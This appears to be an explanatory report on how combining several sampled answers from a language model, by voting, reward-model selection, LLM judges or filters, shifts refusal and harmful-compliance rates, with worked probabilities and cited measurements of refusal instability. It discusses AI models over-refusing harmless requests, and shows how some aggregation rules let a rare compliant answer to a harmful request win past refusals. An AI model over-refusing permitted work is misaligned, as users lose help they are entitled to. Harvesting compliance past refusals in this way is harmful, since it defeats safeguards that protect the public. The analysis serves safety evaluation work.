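# How Combining Several AI Samples Changes Refusal and Harmful Output Rates

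## Sampling several answers and returning one

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer the same prompt differently each time it runs. Many developers build systems that draw several answers to one prompt, compare them and return one to the user. Each answer is a candidate, n is the number of candidates, and the procedure that turns n candidates into one reply is an aggregation rule. Researchers designed the common aggregation rules mainly to make answers more accurate or more useful. The rules also affect safety, because on some requests a model refuses in one sample and helps in another, and the rule determines which answer the user gets.

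### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model samples the next token, meaning it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Each pick changes the probabilities for all later picks, so two answers can begin the same way and then diverge. A sample that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal, and one that opens with a list of materials will usually continue as help.

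The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters* recommends a starting value of 1.0. Developers can also set a cut-off called top-P, which removes unlikely tokens before the pick. If the leading tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a top-P of 0.5 means only the first two can be picked.

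At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes every answer to a prompt identical, but in practice some variation remains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines drew 1,000 answers at temperature 0 to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from an open Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When the company kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

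The refusal probability, r, is the chance that a single sample for a given prompt is a refusal. It depends on the prompt, the model and the sampling settings. It may be close to 1 for a request that openly seeks help with a murder, and close to 0 for a request for a soup recipe. The aggregation rule matters most for prompts between these extremes, because a handful of samples is likely to include both refusals and helpful answers.

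### Why systems draw several candidates

Several samples are more likely than one to include a good answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on coding and tool-use tasks, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 16. However, every selection method tested, including GPT-5 as an outside checker, picked a correct candidate less often than a perfect selector would have from the same set.

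Even imperfect selection improves the returned answers. In the experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored the candidates and the system returned the highest-scoring one. The returned answers beat a single sample by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. The candidates' average quality hardly changed, so the gain came from selection. Aggregation affects refusals in the same way, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include the kind of answer the selector favours.

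### Four families of aggregation rule

Voting returns the most common answer. A majority vote requires more than half of the candidates to agree, while a plurality vote requires only that one group be the largest. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form, self-consistency, for problems where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The system samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. With 40 samples per question, the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on a test of school mathematics rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes self-consistency as often used with written-out reasoning in modern models.

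Wang and colleagues restricted their method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, because voting requires answers that match, and two essays almost never do. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) instead converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the answers whose numbers are close together, and returns a representative of the largest group. On open-ended text, this did no better than returning an arbitrary sample, because the samples varied too little for selection to help. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) points out that voting can also miss the correct answer, which is often among the candidates but not the most common one.

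Best-of-n chooses an answer by score instead of by counting. A reward model, trained on preference data, gives each candidate a numerical score, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The approach goes back to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied it to long answers written with the help of a web browser, drawing 4, 16 or 64 candidates at a time. Human raters preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that developers can add best-of-n to almost any model without further training, but warn that a larger n makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

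An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to rate the candidates or pick the best one. The judge may be the same model that wrote the candidates, as in Universal Self-Consistency, which *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes as an extension of voting to long answers. The selection depends only on how the judge ranks candidates for the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of a judge whose scores separate easy prompts from hard ones but are the same for all four candidates for one prompt. Such a judge looks accurate across a whole dataset, but its choice for that prompt is random.

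In filtering followed by ranking, a test removes unacceptable candidates and a scorer then ranks the rest. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) dropped runs that crashed or produced no well-formed answer, then used a judge to score the rest partly on how definite their answers were. A safety filter instead uses a classifier to reject candidates it labels unsafe. If no candidate passes, the system can abstain by returning no answer. A safety filter should normally let refusals through, but a judge that rewards definite answers may well mark them down.

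### Refusal, compliance and harm

A refusal declines to give the requested help. Harmful compliance gives harmful help, while partial compliance gives general information but withholds the dangerous detail. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorts model answers into similar categories: REFUSE, PARTIAL and COMPLY. Over-refusal is the mistake of refusing a harmless request. For example, a model that refused all virology questions would refuse students as well as would-be attackers.

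These categories can be hard to tell apart. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved its models away from a choice between full help and flat refusal. Its main example is a technical question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge by battery from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3 model answered the question in full but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in words that sounded more malicious. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in the newer way, replied to the original question with an apology, withheld the figures, named the safety standards for professional displays and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A program that searches for apologies would record that reply as a refusal, though a human reader might call it partial compliance.

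Some refusals come from separate safety classifiers rather than from the model's own text. Anthropic's documentation page *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when these classifiers decline a request, the developer's software receives a status value of "refusal". A developer who aggregates several answers has to decide how to handle that value, and software that compares only the text could easily miss it.

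Refusal rの rate and harmful output rate are different measurements. When an aggregation rule turns a refusal into an answer, the user may be better off because the refusal was a mistake. The answer may also be harmless because it is vague, wrong or unusable. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels refusals and harmful help separately and counts repetitive or unclear answers as neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. It also counts an answer as harmful if it supplies usable help, even if the answer contains a warning or a refusal phrase. Definitions also vary by task. Under the grading instructions in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), "I don't know" is a refusal when the question is factual, but for a dangerous request the grader records only whether the answer gave actionable harmful help.

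Larsen's figures show that a difference in refusal rates can overstate the difference in compliance. On the same 876 harmful prompts, Google's Gemma 3 12B refused in 78.5% of its answers and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B in 92.5%, a gap of 14 points. Partial answers accounted for more than half of that gap. Direct compliance made up about 7% of Gemma's answers and 1% of Qwen's. A response counted as direct compliance if it answered the request, even if it was too poor to help anyone.

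A drop in refusals could mean that a system has become more dangerous or only that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Many safety tests therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, alongside or instead of a refusal rate. Yuan and colleagues went further and graded safety and helpfulness separately for benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts.

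### One request, five candidates

The pyrotechnic question is a good test case because a display technician or a bomb-maker could ask it. Suppose a system samples five candidate answers and gets two refusals and three compliant answers. The reward scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Content | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal: a one-line apology | 0.2 |
| B | Refusal: explains the risk and suggests a licensed technician | 0.7 |
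| C | Compliance: the figures and nothing else | 0.5 |
| D | Compliance: the same figures with a short explanation | 0.6 |
| E | Compliance: the same figures with a parts list and troubleshooting advice | 0.9 |

A model might generate five answers to a request, of which A and B refuse and C, D and E comply. A majority vote favors complying, but the system must still choose which compliant answer to return. If it takes the first, the user receives C. Selecting with a reward model returns E, the most detailed answer and so potentially the most dangerous. A rule that refuses if any answer is a refusal returns A or B. The same five answers can therefore give the user a refusal or a parts list, depending on the selection rule.

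Small changes to the set-up alter these results. If C, D and E had given three conflicting sets of figures, and the system had grouped all refusals together but separated the other answers by their figures, the two refusals would have been the largest group and won a plurality vote. If the reward model had scored B at 0.95, best-of-n would have returned a refusal despite the three-to-two split, because it selects the highest score regardless of how many candidates are on each side. A safety filter that rejected C, D and E would leave the ranking stage to choose between A and B. The same filter would have no effect if it classified the request as ordinary electrical work and passed all five.

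None of this determines which answer the user should have received. For the technician, A is arguably an over-refusal and C is useful, but for the bomb-maker, C, D and E are all harmful compliance. Judging by GPT-5's reply to the question, OpenAI's policy would favour something close to B for both.

A and B are minority refusals, meaning refusals that appear in fewer than half of the candidates for a prompt. Two refusals in five would be unsurprising if r were 0.4, but another five samples from the same model could contain none, or four. At that value of r, a system that returns a single sample answers this request 60% of the time, which is the baseline for comparison. The question is whether aggregation systematically raises that rate, either by outvoting minority refusals or by selecting for compliance through the scores, and whether the answers that replace those refusals are harmful.

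## How much refusals vary between samples

An aggregation rule can change the outcome only when the samples disagree, so its effect depends on how many prompts have a refusal probability well away from 0 and 1.

### Why an average refusal rate is not enough

Published safety tests usually give one refusal rate per model, averaged over all the prompts. For example, two hypothetical models might both have an average refusal rate of 80% on the same ten prompts. Model A refuses each prompt 80% of the time, while Model B always refuses eight of the prompts and never refuses the other two. The models respond very differently once a system draws three candidates per prompt.

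| Rule | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Return a single sample | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the majority of three | 89.6% | 80% |
| Refuse if any of three refuses | 99.2% | 80% |
| Help if any of three helps | 51.2% | 80% |

If samples are independent, all three of model A's candidates refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so a rule that selects any available helpful answer will find one almost half the time. All three help with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so a rule that selects any available refusal will almost always find one. Model B gives the same kind of answer all three times, so no rule changes its refusal rate. Predicting how aggregation will affect a real model therefore requires knowing the spread of r over prompts as well as its average.

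### Four small models, twenty samples per prompt

Larsen made the most detailed measurements, putting 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The current version of the paper lists the source of the prompts as AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, while the first version listed a different set, BeaverTails. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of tokens). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

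Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1% of its answers, partly complied in 10.9% and complied in 5.9%. On 68% of the prompts, all 20 answers got the same label. On another 17.7%, the labels varied but at least 16 answers agreed. Larsen classes the remaining 14.3% of prompts, where fewer than 16 answers agreed, as unstable.

Copyright requests were the least stable. Of the 112 prompts that asked for protected text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Copyright therefore seems to account for most of the unstable prompts, and reproducing a song lyric is a much smaller problem than providing a working exploit. Prompts with alarming words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable.

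To compare the models, Larsen labeled all 70,080 answers with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The share of prompts with a flip was 18.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.8% for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 also refused most often, and Gemma least often. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that a model that refuses often doesn't necessarily refuse consistently.

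A flip between refusal and partial compliance matters less than one between refusal and full compliance. The average flip rate over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as full compliance.

Of the 3,504 pairs of model and prompt, 454 (13%) produced at least one compliant answer. If about 11% of pairs mixed compliance with other answers, fewer than 2% complied every time. The models thus look more like model B than model A on most prompts, but most of the prompts that drew any compliance drew it in only some of the samples. Among the 454 pairs, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two, so a selector that favours compliance would often have compliant answers to choose from on those prompts.

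### What temperature does

Some of the disagreement in the pooled figures comes from mixing four temperatures. A deployed system normally draws all its candidates at one temperature, so Larsen's figures for five seeds at a fixed temperature are more relevant. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one flip.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
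| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Disagreement between samples rose with temperature, though for Qwen 3 it levelled off after 0.3. Compliance did not rise, and Llama's compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that some of the more random answers were too incoherent to count as help.

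Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found that temperature had little effect on the average failure rate. The study put 90 risky prompts to four models up to 100 times each and counted an answer as a failure if it was harmful, did not refuse when it should have, or was gibberish. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the failure rate hardly changed for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B it fell from about 8% to 3%, but most of that model's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the drop is little evidence of a change in refusals. For all four models, more prompts had produced at least one failure after 100 answers than after three.

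Small rounding differences on the server cause the disagreement at temperature 0, just as they caused the variation in the Feynman answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated whole test runs at this setting. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, depending on the model, and the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so most of them did not show up in the averages.

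### Newer and larger models

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) aimed to develop a method for keeping refusals stable at high temperatures, but they also measured ordinary sampling in seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B. They found the prompts that each model refused at temperature 0, drew ten samples for each of these prompts, and counted how often at least one sample was a coherent answer that did not refuse.

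At temperature 1.0, that happened on 3.2% of the refused prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.8% for Gemma 4 12B, 14.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. At temperature 2.0, which is higher than most systems use, the rate ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% across the seven models. The largest model was no more consistent than the rest, so size alone does not appear to remove the problem.

Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 flipped on 23.6% of prompts in Larsen's test but only 3.2% in the test by Howard and colleagues, even though the latter drew twice as many samples. Several differences probably contribute. Larsen counted a move from refusal to partial compliance as a flip, included prompts that the model did not normally refuse, and sampled from all tokens, however improbable. Howard and colleagues used only two labels, started from prompts the model had already refused, and excluded unlikely tokens.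 A figure for how often refusals vary is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, labels and sampling settings.

The results of Howard and colleagues also suggest that the variation is concentrated. At temperature 1.0, about 1.3% of Llama's individual samples failed to preserve the original refusal. If every prompt had carried that same small risk, about 12% of prompts should have produced at least one failure in ten samples. The observed figure of 3.2% points instead to a small group of prompts on which the model fails to refuse fairly often. (The 1.3% includes any garbled answers, which the 3.2% leaves out, so the true contrast may be smaller.)

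Evidence on frontier models is more indirect. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests, five times each at temperature 0.7. The requests involved proteins ranging from harmless human ones to dangerous toxins. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time, and their decisions differed in only 6 of 703 matched trials. If both models had refused every prompt with probability 0.75, they would have differed in about 264. For both models, r must therefore be very close to 0 or 1 on these prompts, including the harmless ones, about a third of which they refused.

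The next version, Opus 4.7, fits the same pattern. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered. The two models gave different decisions in 113 trials, close to the 115 expected if all five trials on each of those prompts had changed from an answer to a refusal.

However, this consistency may not come from the models themselves. Weidener and colleagues attribute 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models to the same safety-policy reason, and think a filter in the company's service may be responsible. A filter that reads only the prompt would block all five samples or none. Either way, a developer who draws samples through that service can change almost nothing by aggregating them on prompts like these, because they vary so little.

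Other models in the test did vary. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times out of 75. Each prompt was run five times, so the total would be a multiple of five if the model had always given the same prompt the same treatment. At least one prompt therefore got a mix of refusals and answers, but the number of such prompts could be anywhere from one to 15. Overall refusal rates, such as GPT-5.5's 65.8% on the main set, also don't show how many prompts got mixed responses.

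The largest gap in the evidence is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the newer Qwen and Gemma models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B with reasoning on complied with 38% of the requests in its test, the highest rate of any model there, but this is also an average and doesn't show how much decisions vary between samples. Sampling a new chain of thought each time could make the final decision more variable, or different chains of thought could lead to the same decision. Finding out would take dozens of samples per prompt from current frontier models with reasoning on, and there seems to be no published data of that kind.

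Data on harmless prompts are nearly as scarce. Howard and colleagues used many harmless prompts, but their ten-sample results combine them with the harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal in 21 open models with more than 7 million answers, but they generated all of them at temperature 0, so they studied average rates rather than variation between samples. This variation matters because aggregation could reduce over-refusal only on harmless prompts that the model sometimes answers.

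### How reliable the refusal labels are

All of these figures depend on what a person, or more often a program, counts as a refusal. The crudest method searches for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked 200 answers from 32 models and found that such a search missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly ones worded indirectly. Trained classifiers do better. On a set of deliberately tricky prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, with the labels that three human readers agreed on. WildGuard matched those labels on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for a phrase search. The readers agreed with one another on only 89.7% to 95.3% of answers.

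High agreement with human readers can also make a classifier look better than it is. The classifier in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) matched two human readers about 92% of the time, but 86% of the sample were refusals, so a program that labeled everything a refusal would have scored almost as well.

Errors in automatic labelling tend to be answers wrongly labelled as refusals. Howard and colleagues had three people label 50 answers, and the automatic panel differed from the majority on five, each time by wrongly labelling the answer a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven of eight errors were of this kind. Published refusal rates therefore probably include some answers that gave help.

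The line between partial compliance and the other two labels is harder to draw. Larsen's two judge models gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 answers that both rated. Claude applied the refusal label more strictly. Of the answers that Llama 70B labelled as refusals, Claude labelled 1,580 as partial compliance and 940 as compliance. Overall, Claude found about 50% more compliant answers than Llama did. Definitions also differ between studies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a harmful answer with the usable details removed as a refusal, whereas Howard and colleagues count any attempt at the request as a non-refusal, even one with warnings.

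Judges agree less about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models label every answer from 21 models. The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

Labelling errors distort flip counts more than averages. Suppose a model refuses a prompt in all 20 samples, and the judge mislabels 1% of answers at random. The measured refusal rate drops only to 99%, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 labels is wrong and the prompt appears to flip. Larsen found that at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, yet the Claude judge labelled those answers inconsistently on nine of the prompts. Labelling errors therefore account for at least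 a ninth of the model's 81 apparent flips at that temperature. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models they had both rated fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though some of the discarded answers were probably real borderline cases. Larsen also classes 14.3% of prompts as unstable for Llama 3.1 8B. This figure is less sensitive to labelling errors, because a prompt counts as unstable only if at least five of its 20 answers differ from the most common label.

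## How voting treats refusals

### A two-way vote

The simplest vote sorts the candidates into refusals and compliant answers and follows the larger group. If the candidates are independent, the probability that the result is a refusal depends only on r and n. Unless a study is named, the figures in this section are calculated from assumed values of r, not measured.

The number of refusals among n independent candidates follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k refusals is C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k candidates out of n. With five candidates, the majority refuses when k is 3, 4 or 5. At r = 0.3, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to 0.163 when rounded after summing. A system that returns one sample refuses this prompt 30% of the time, while a vote of five refuses it 16.3% of the time and a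 vote of 15 refuses it 5.0% of the time.

When most samples refuse, voting raises the refusal rate instead. At r = 0.7, a majority refuses with probability 0.837 for five candidates and 0.950 for 15. At r = 0.9, voting over five candidates cuts compliance from 10% to 0.9%. Voting therefore makes the less common response rarer, whether that is refusal or compliance. It has no effect at r = 0.5, and near that point its effect grows slowly as candidates are added. At r = 0.45, a majority of 15 candidates still refuses about 35% of the time.

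An even number of candidates can produce a tie. With four candidates and r = 0.3, a two-two split occurs 26.5% of the time. If ties count as compliance, the system refuses 8.4% of the time. If they count as refusals, it refuses 34.8% of the time, more than the 30% rate for a single sample.

Software settles ties in different ways. DSPy is a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, and a copy of its majority function on Hugging Face gives priority to earlier answers. In a two-two split, the result is random because either kind of answer is equally likely to come first. MLflow, a toolkit for developing and testing AI systems, has a function that combines the verdicts of several judges by vote and breaks ties by choosing the value that comes first alphabetically. If a developer reused that function on the labels "comply" and "refuse", every tie would be resolved as "comply".

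### The same average, more extreme prompts

Suppose half the prompts in a test have r = 0.3 and the other half have r = 0.7. The average refusal rate for single samples is 50%. With a vote of 15 samples, the system refuses the first half 5% of the time and the second half 95% of the time. The average is still 50%, so a test that reported only the average would show no effect.

Voting makes the model's most common response to a prompt even more common, whether or not it is the right one, so whether users are better off depends on which prompts are harmful. If the prompts with r = 0.7 are harmful, harmful compliance and over-refusal both fall from 30% to 5%. If the prompts with r = 0.3 are harmful instead, both rates rise from 70% to 95%.

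The average refusal rate can also change direction as n grows. If half the prompts have r = 0.2 and half have r = 0.55, single samples refuse 37.5% of the time on average. A vote of five lowers that to 32.6%, because it removes most of the refusals from the first half and adds few to the second. But with enough candidates, the system refuses almost everything in the second half, and the average rises to about 50%. A developer who tested only five candidates could wrongly conclude that a vote of 500 would also reduce refusals.

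Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found the same pattern for accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions. Moving from one sample to a vote of 64 lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on 56.6% of the questions, including a 47-point drop on one. Its average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% because of large gains on a few questions.

### When compliant answers split the vote

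In self-consistency, Wang and colleagues count each distinct final answer separately rather than grouping all compliant answers together, so two compliant candidates with different figures count against each other as well as against the refusals.

If a prompt has r = 0.3 and its compliant samples divide evenly among four answers, each answer has a probability of 17.5%. If the software groups all refusals together, they are the most common single result even though 70% of samples comply. With five candidates and random tie-breaking, the vote returns a refusal 37.2% of the time. With 15 candidates it does so 50.7% of the time, approaching 100% as n grows. A two-way vote between refusal and compliance would return a refusal 16.3% of the time with five candidates and 5.0% with 15. Adding candidates therefore makes refusals more common if the software counts the four compliant answers separately,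 and less common if it counts them as one group.

More generally, if compliant answers divide evenly among m groups, refusals win with enough samples whenever r is above 1/(m + 1). With four groups, the threshold is 20%.

Refusals can also split across different wordings. Suppose a model refuses a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, in three equally common wordings, and answers "yes" the other 40% of the time. Software that compares exact text counts three groups of 20% and one of 40%, so it returns "yes".

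Whoever designs the vote must also decide how to count partial compliance. Five candidates might include two refusals, one partial answer and two fully compliant ones. Counting the partial answer as a refusal gives a majority for refusing, counting it as compliant gives a majority for helping, and counting it separately gives a tie.

Vote splitting among compliant answers may also affect how dangerous the winning ones are. Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. If this also holds for dangerous questions, wrong answers will split the vote and lose to refusals, while accurate answers will agree and win. A plurality vote would then block many harmless errors and let through the information that the model gives correctly most often. This is an inference from their hypothesis, which they tested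 on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems.

### Refusals that never reach the count

Before counting votes, the software has to extract a final answer from each candidate. Wang and colleagues did this for arithmetic by taking the first number after the words "The answer is". A refusal rarely contains that phrase, so its effect on the vote depends on what the software does when it finds no answer.

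Many systems discard such candidates. Scorio, a library of aggregation methods, excludes empty or missing answers from every selection rule. If no valid answer remains, it can return −1 instead of the winning candidate's position. Bahuguna also dropped samples with no extractable answer instead of counting them as wrong. This made little difference on science questions, where one run of Qwen 2.5 7B produced only 63 such samples out of 12,672.

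When a model usually refuses a prompt, the same convention lets a single compliant candidate win with 100% of the valid votes. The system withholds an answer only if all n candidates refuse, which has probability rⁿ. At r = 0.9, that probability is 0.59 for five candidates, 0.21 for 15 and about 0.015 for 40. A developer who adds a five-candidate vote to make the system more reliable therefore also raises compliance from 10% to 41%. If all five candidates refuse, the vote has no refusal text to return, so the developer must decide what the user sees.

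Other software keeps failed extractions in the count. In the AReaL training system, a script from the open-source group inclusionAI picks the most common extracted string without first removing empty ones. If each refusal produces an empty string, the script counts them all as votes for the same answer. OpenAI's code for a set of school mathematics problems, reproduced in a guide by joaquincampo, labels every answer without a recognisable result "[invalid]". OpenAI wrote the code to mark answers right or wrong, but a plain vote over its output would also group all refusals together, along with any garbled answers.

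A third approach is to stop the vote when a verdict is missing. MLflow's function for combining judges raises an error if any judge returns no value, so that a partial set of verdicts can't produce a misleading result. If the same rule were applied to candidate answers, and refusals counted as missing, one refusal among five candidates would block the answer.

The table compares these conventions for five candidates. It shows the chance that the user gets no compliant answer because the system either refuses or returns nothing.

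| Rule | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a single sample | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Two-way majority | 0.9% | 16.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| Plurality, refusals as one group, compliance split evenly four ways | 6.3% | 37.2% | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Discard refusals, then vote | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 16.8% | 59.0% |
| Stop if any candidate refuses | 41.0% | 83.2% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

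A product's documentation could describe every row except the first as a "majority vote of five samples". At r = 0.7, the system withholds an answer between 17% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the row.

Real implementations can be harder to classify. By default, the DSPy function ignores an answer only if it is empty after the code cleans up the text. It would therefore count "I can't help with that" as a vote, but would probably treat a refusal in different words as a different answer. An example in *Filters*, a documentation page for the common testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, searches 64 outputs for "The answer is" followed by a number and then takes a majority vote. The page does not specify how an output without that phrase enters the vote, so a developer would have to check the code.

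*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested voting on eight models, with 20 samples per question from six models and fewer from the other two. The voting rule returned the most common option that a verifier had confirmed. A sample that declines to choose an option seems unable to win under this rule, although declining may be the safest response to a medical question with conflicting evidence.

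It also matters whether a system discards refusals before or after the first vote. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) divided 128 samples per question into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted with failed extractions included, and the baseline majority vote then excluded any group whose result was a failure. If the system treated refusals as failures and r were 0.9, at least one group would produce an answer less than 1% of the time, counting a four-four tie within a group as a failure. Discarding refusals from the 128 samples before any voting would leave at least one answer in all but about one case in 700,000.

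### Voting on free text

Most harmful requests ask for instructions or explanations, and answers to them almost never match exactly. The two main workarounds are asking a language model to find the consensus and measuring how similar the answers are.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) takes the first approach. The system samples several answers, usually eight, and puts them all into one prompt that asks the same model to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". It returns the answer whose number the model gives. The software doesn't parse or count the answers, so no parser discards refusals. If the samples include two refusals and three different sets of instructions, the model determines whether that is a majority for helping or a plurality for refusing.

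Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, hint at how voting treats non-answers, though none of the questions called for a safety refusal. A second model judged whether each answer was informative. For Google's PaLM 2-L, 94.6% of randomly chosen candidates were informative, compared with 99.0% of the answers chosen by universal self-consistency. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate had little room to rise and went from 99.3% to 99.6%. Voting may have filtered out a minority of evasive answers, or the models may simply have preferred answers with more content.

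The model may not follow the majority. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) measured how often the chosen answer belonged to the largest group of matching answers. Averaged over seven tests, universal self-consistency with Llama 3.1 8B chose such an answer 79.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for picking a candidate at random. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 90.1% and 86.2%. Chen and colleagues found closer agreement with an ordinary vote when they used PaLM 2-L on mathematics, though agreement weakened as the number of candidates rose from eight to 16.

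Disagreement among the candidates seems to make this worse. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model choosing among candidates followed the majority most often when nearly all of them were correct or nearly all were wrong, and less often when they were mixed. Asking the model to reflect before choosing made it follow the majority even less. Two refusals and three compliant answers are a mixed set, so the binomial figures poorly predict what universal self-consistency would return.

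How the model decides also varies by task. In examples from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compared mathematical answers step by step but went straight to a conclusion for code. Small changes to the instruction also matter. Chen and colleagues got better summaries by asking for the "most detailed" answer instead of the most consistent one. When some candidates are refusals, that wording would presumably make the model less likely to choose a refusal.

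### Do uniform refusals gain from similarity?

The second approach picks the most typical answer. Oh and Lee convert each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate the cosine similarity S between every pair of lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A candidate's score is the average of exp(S / 0.5) over all the other candidates, and the method selects the candidate with the highest score. The exponential gives extra weight to close matches, so a few unrelated answers do not drag down a good candidate's score.

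Voting by similarity may favor refusals because they tend to be short and alike, while compliant answers can differ in method, order and length. Suppose two refusals have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, three compliant answers have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, and each refusal has a similarity of 0.1 to each compliant answer. Each refusal then scores 2.59 and each compliant answer 1.97, so the system refuses even though most candidates complied.

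If the compliant answers had a similarity of 0.8 with one another, they would score 3.09 and win. The break-even similarity is about 0.69. A lone refusal among five candidates has no close match and loses in both cases, so with the first set of similarities, the system refuses whenever at least two of the five candidates are refusals. At r = 0.3, this happens 47% of the time, compared with 16.3% under a two-way vote.

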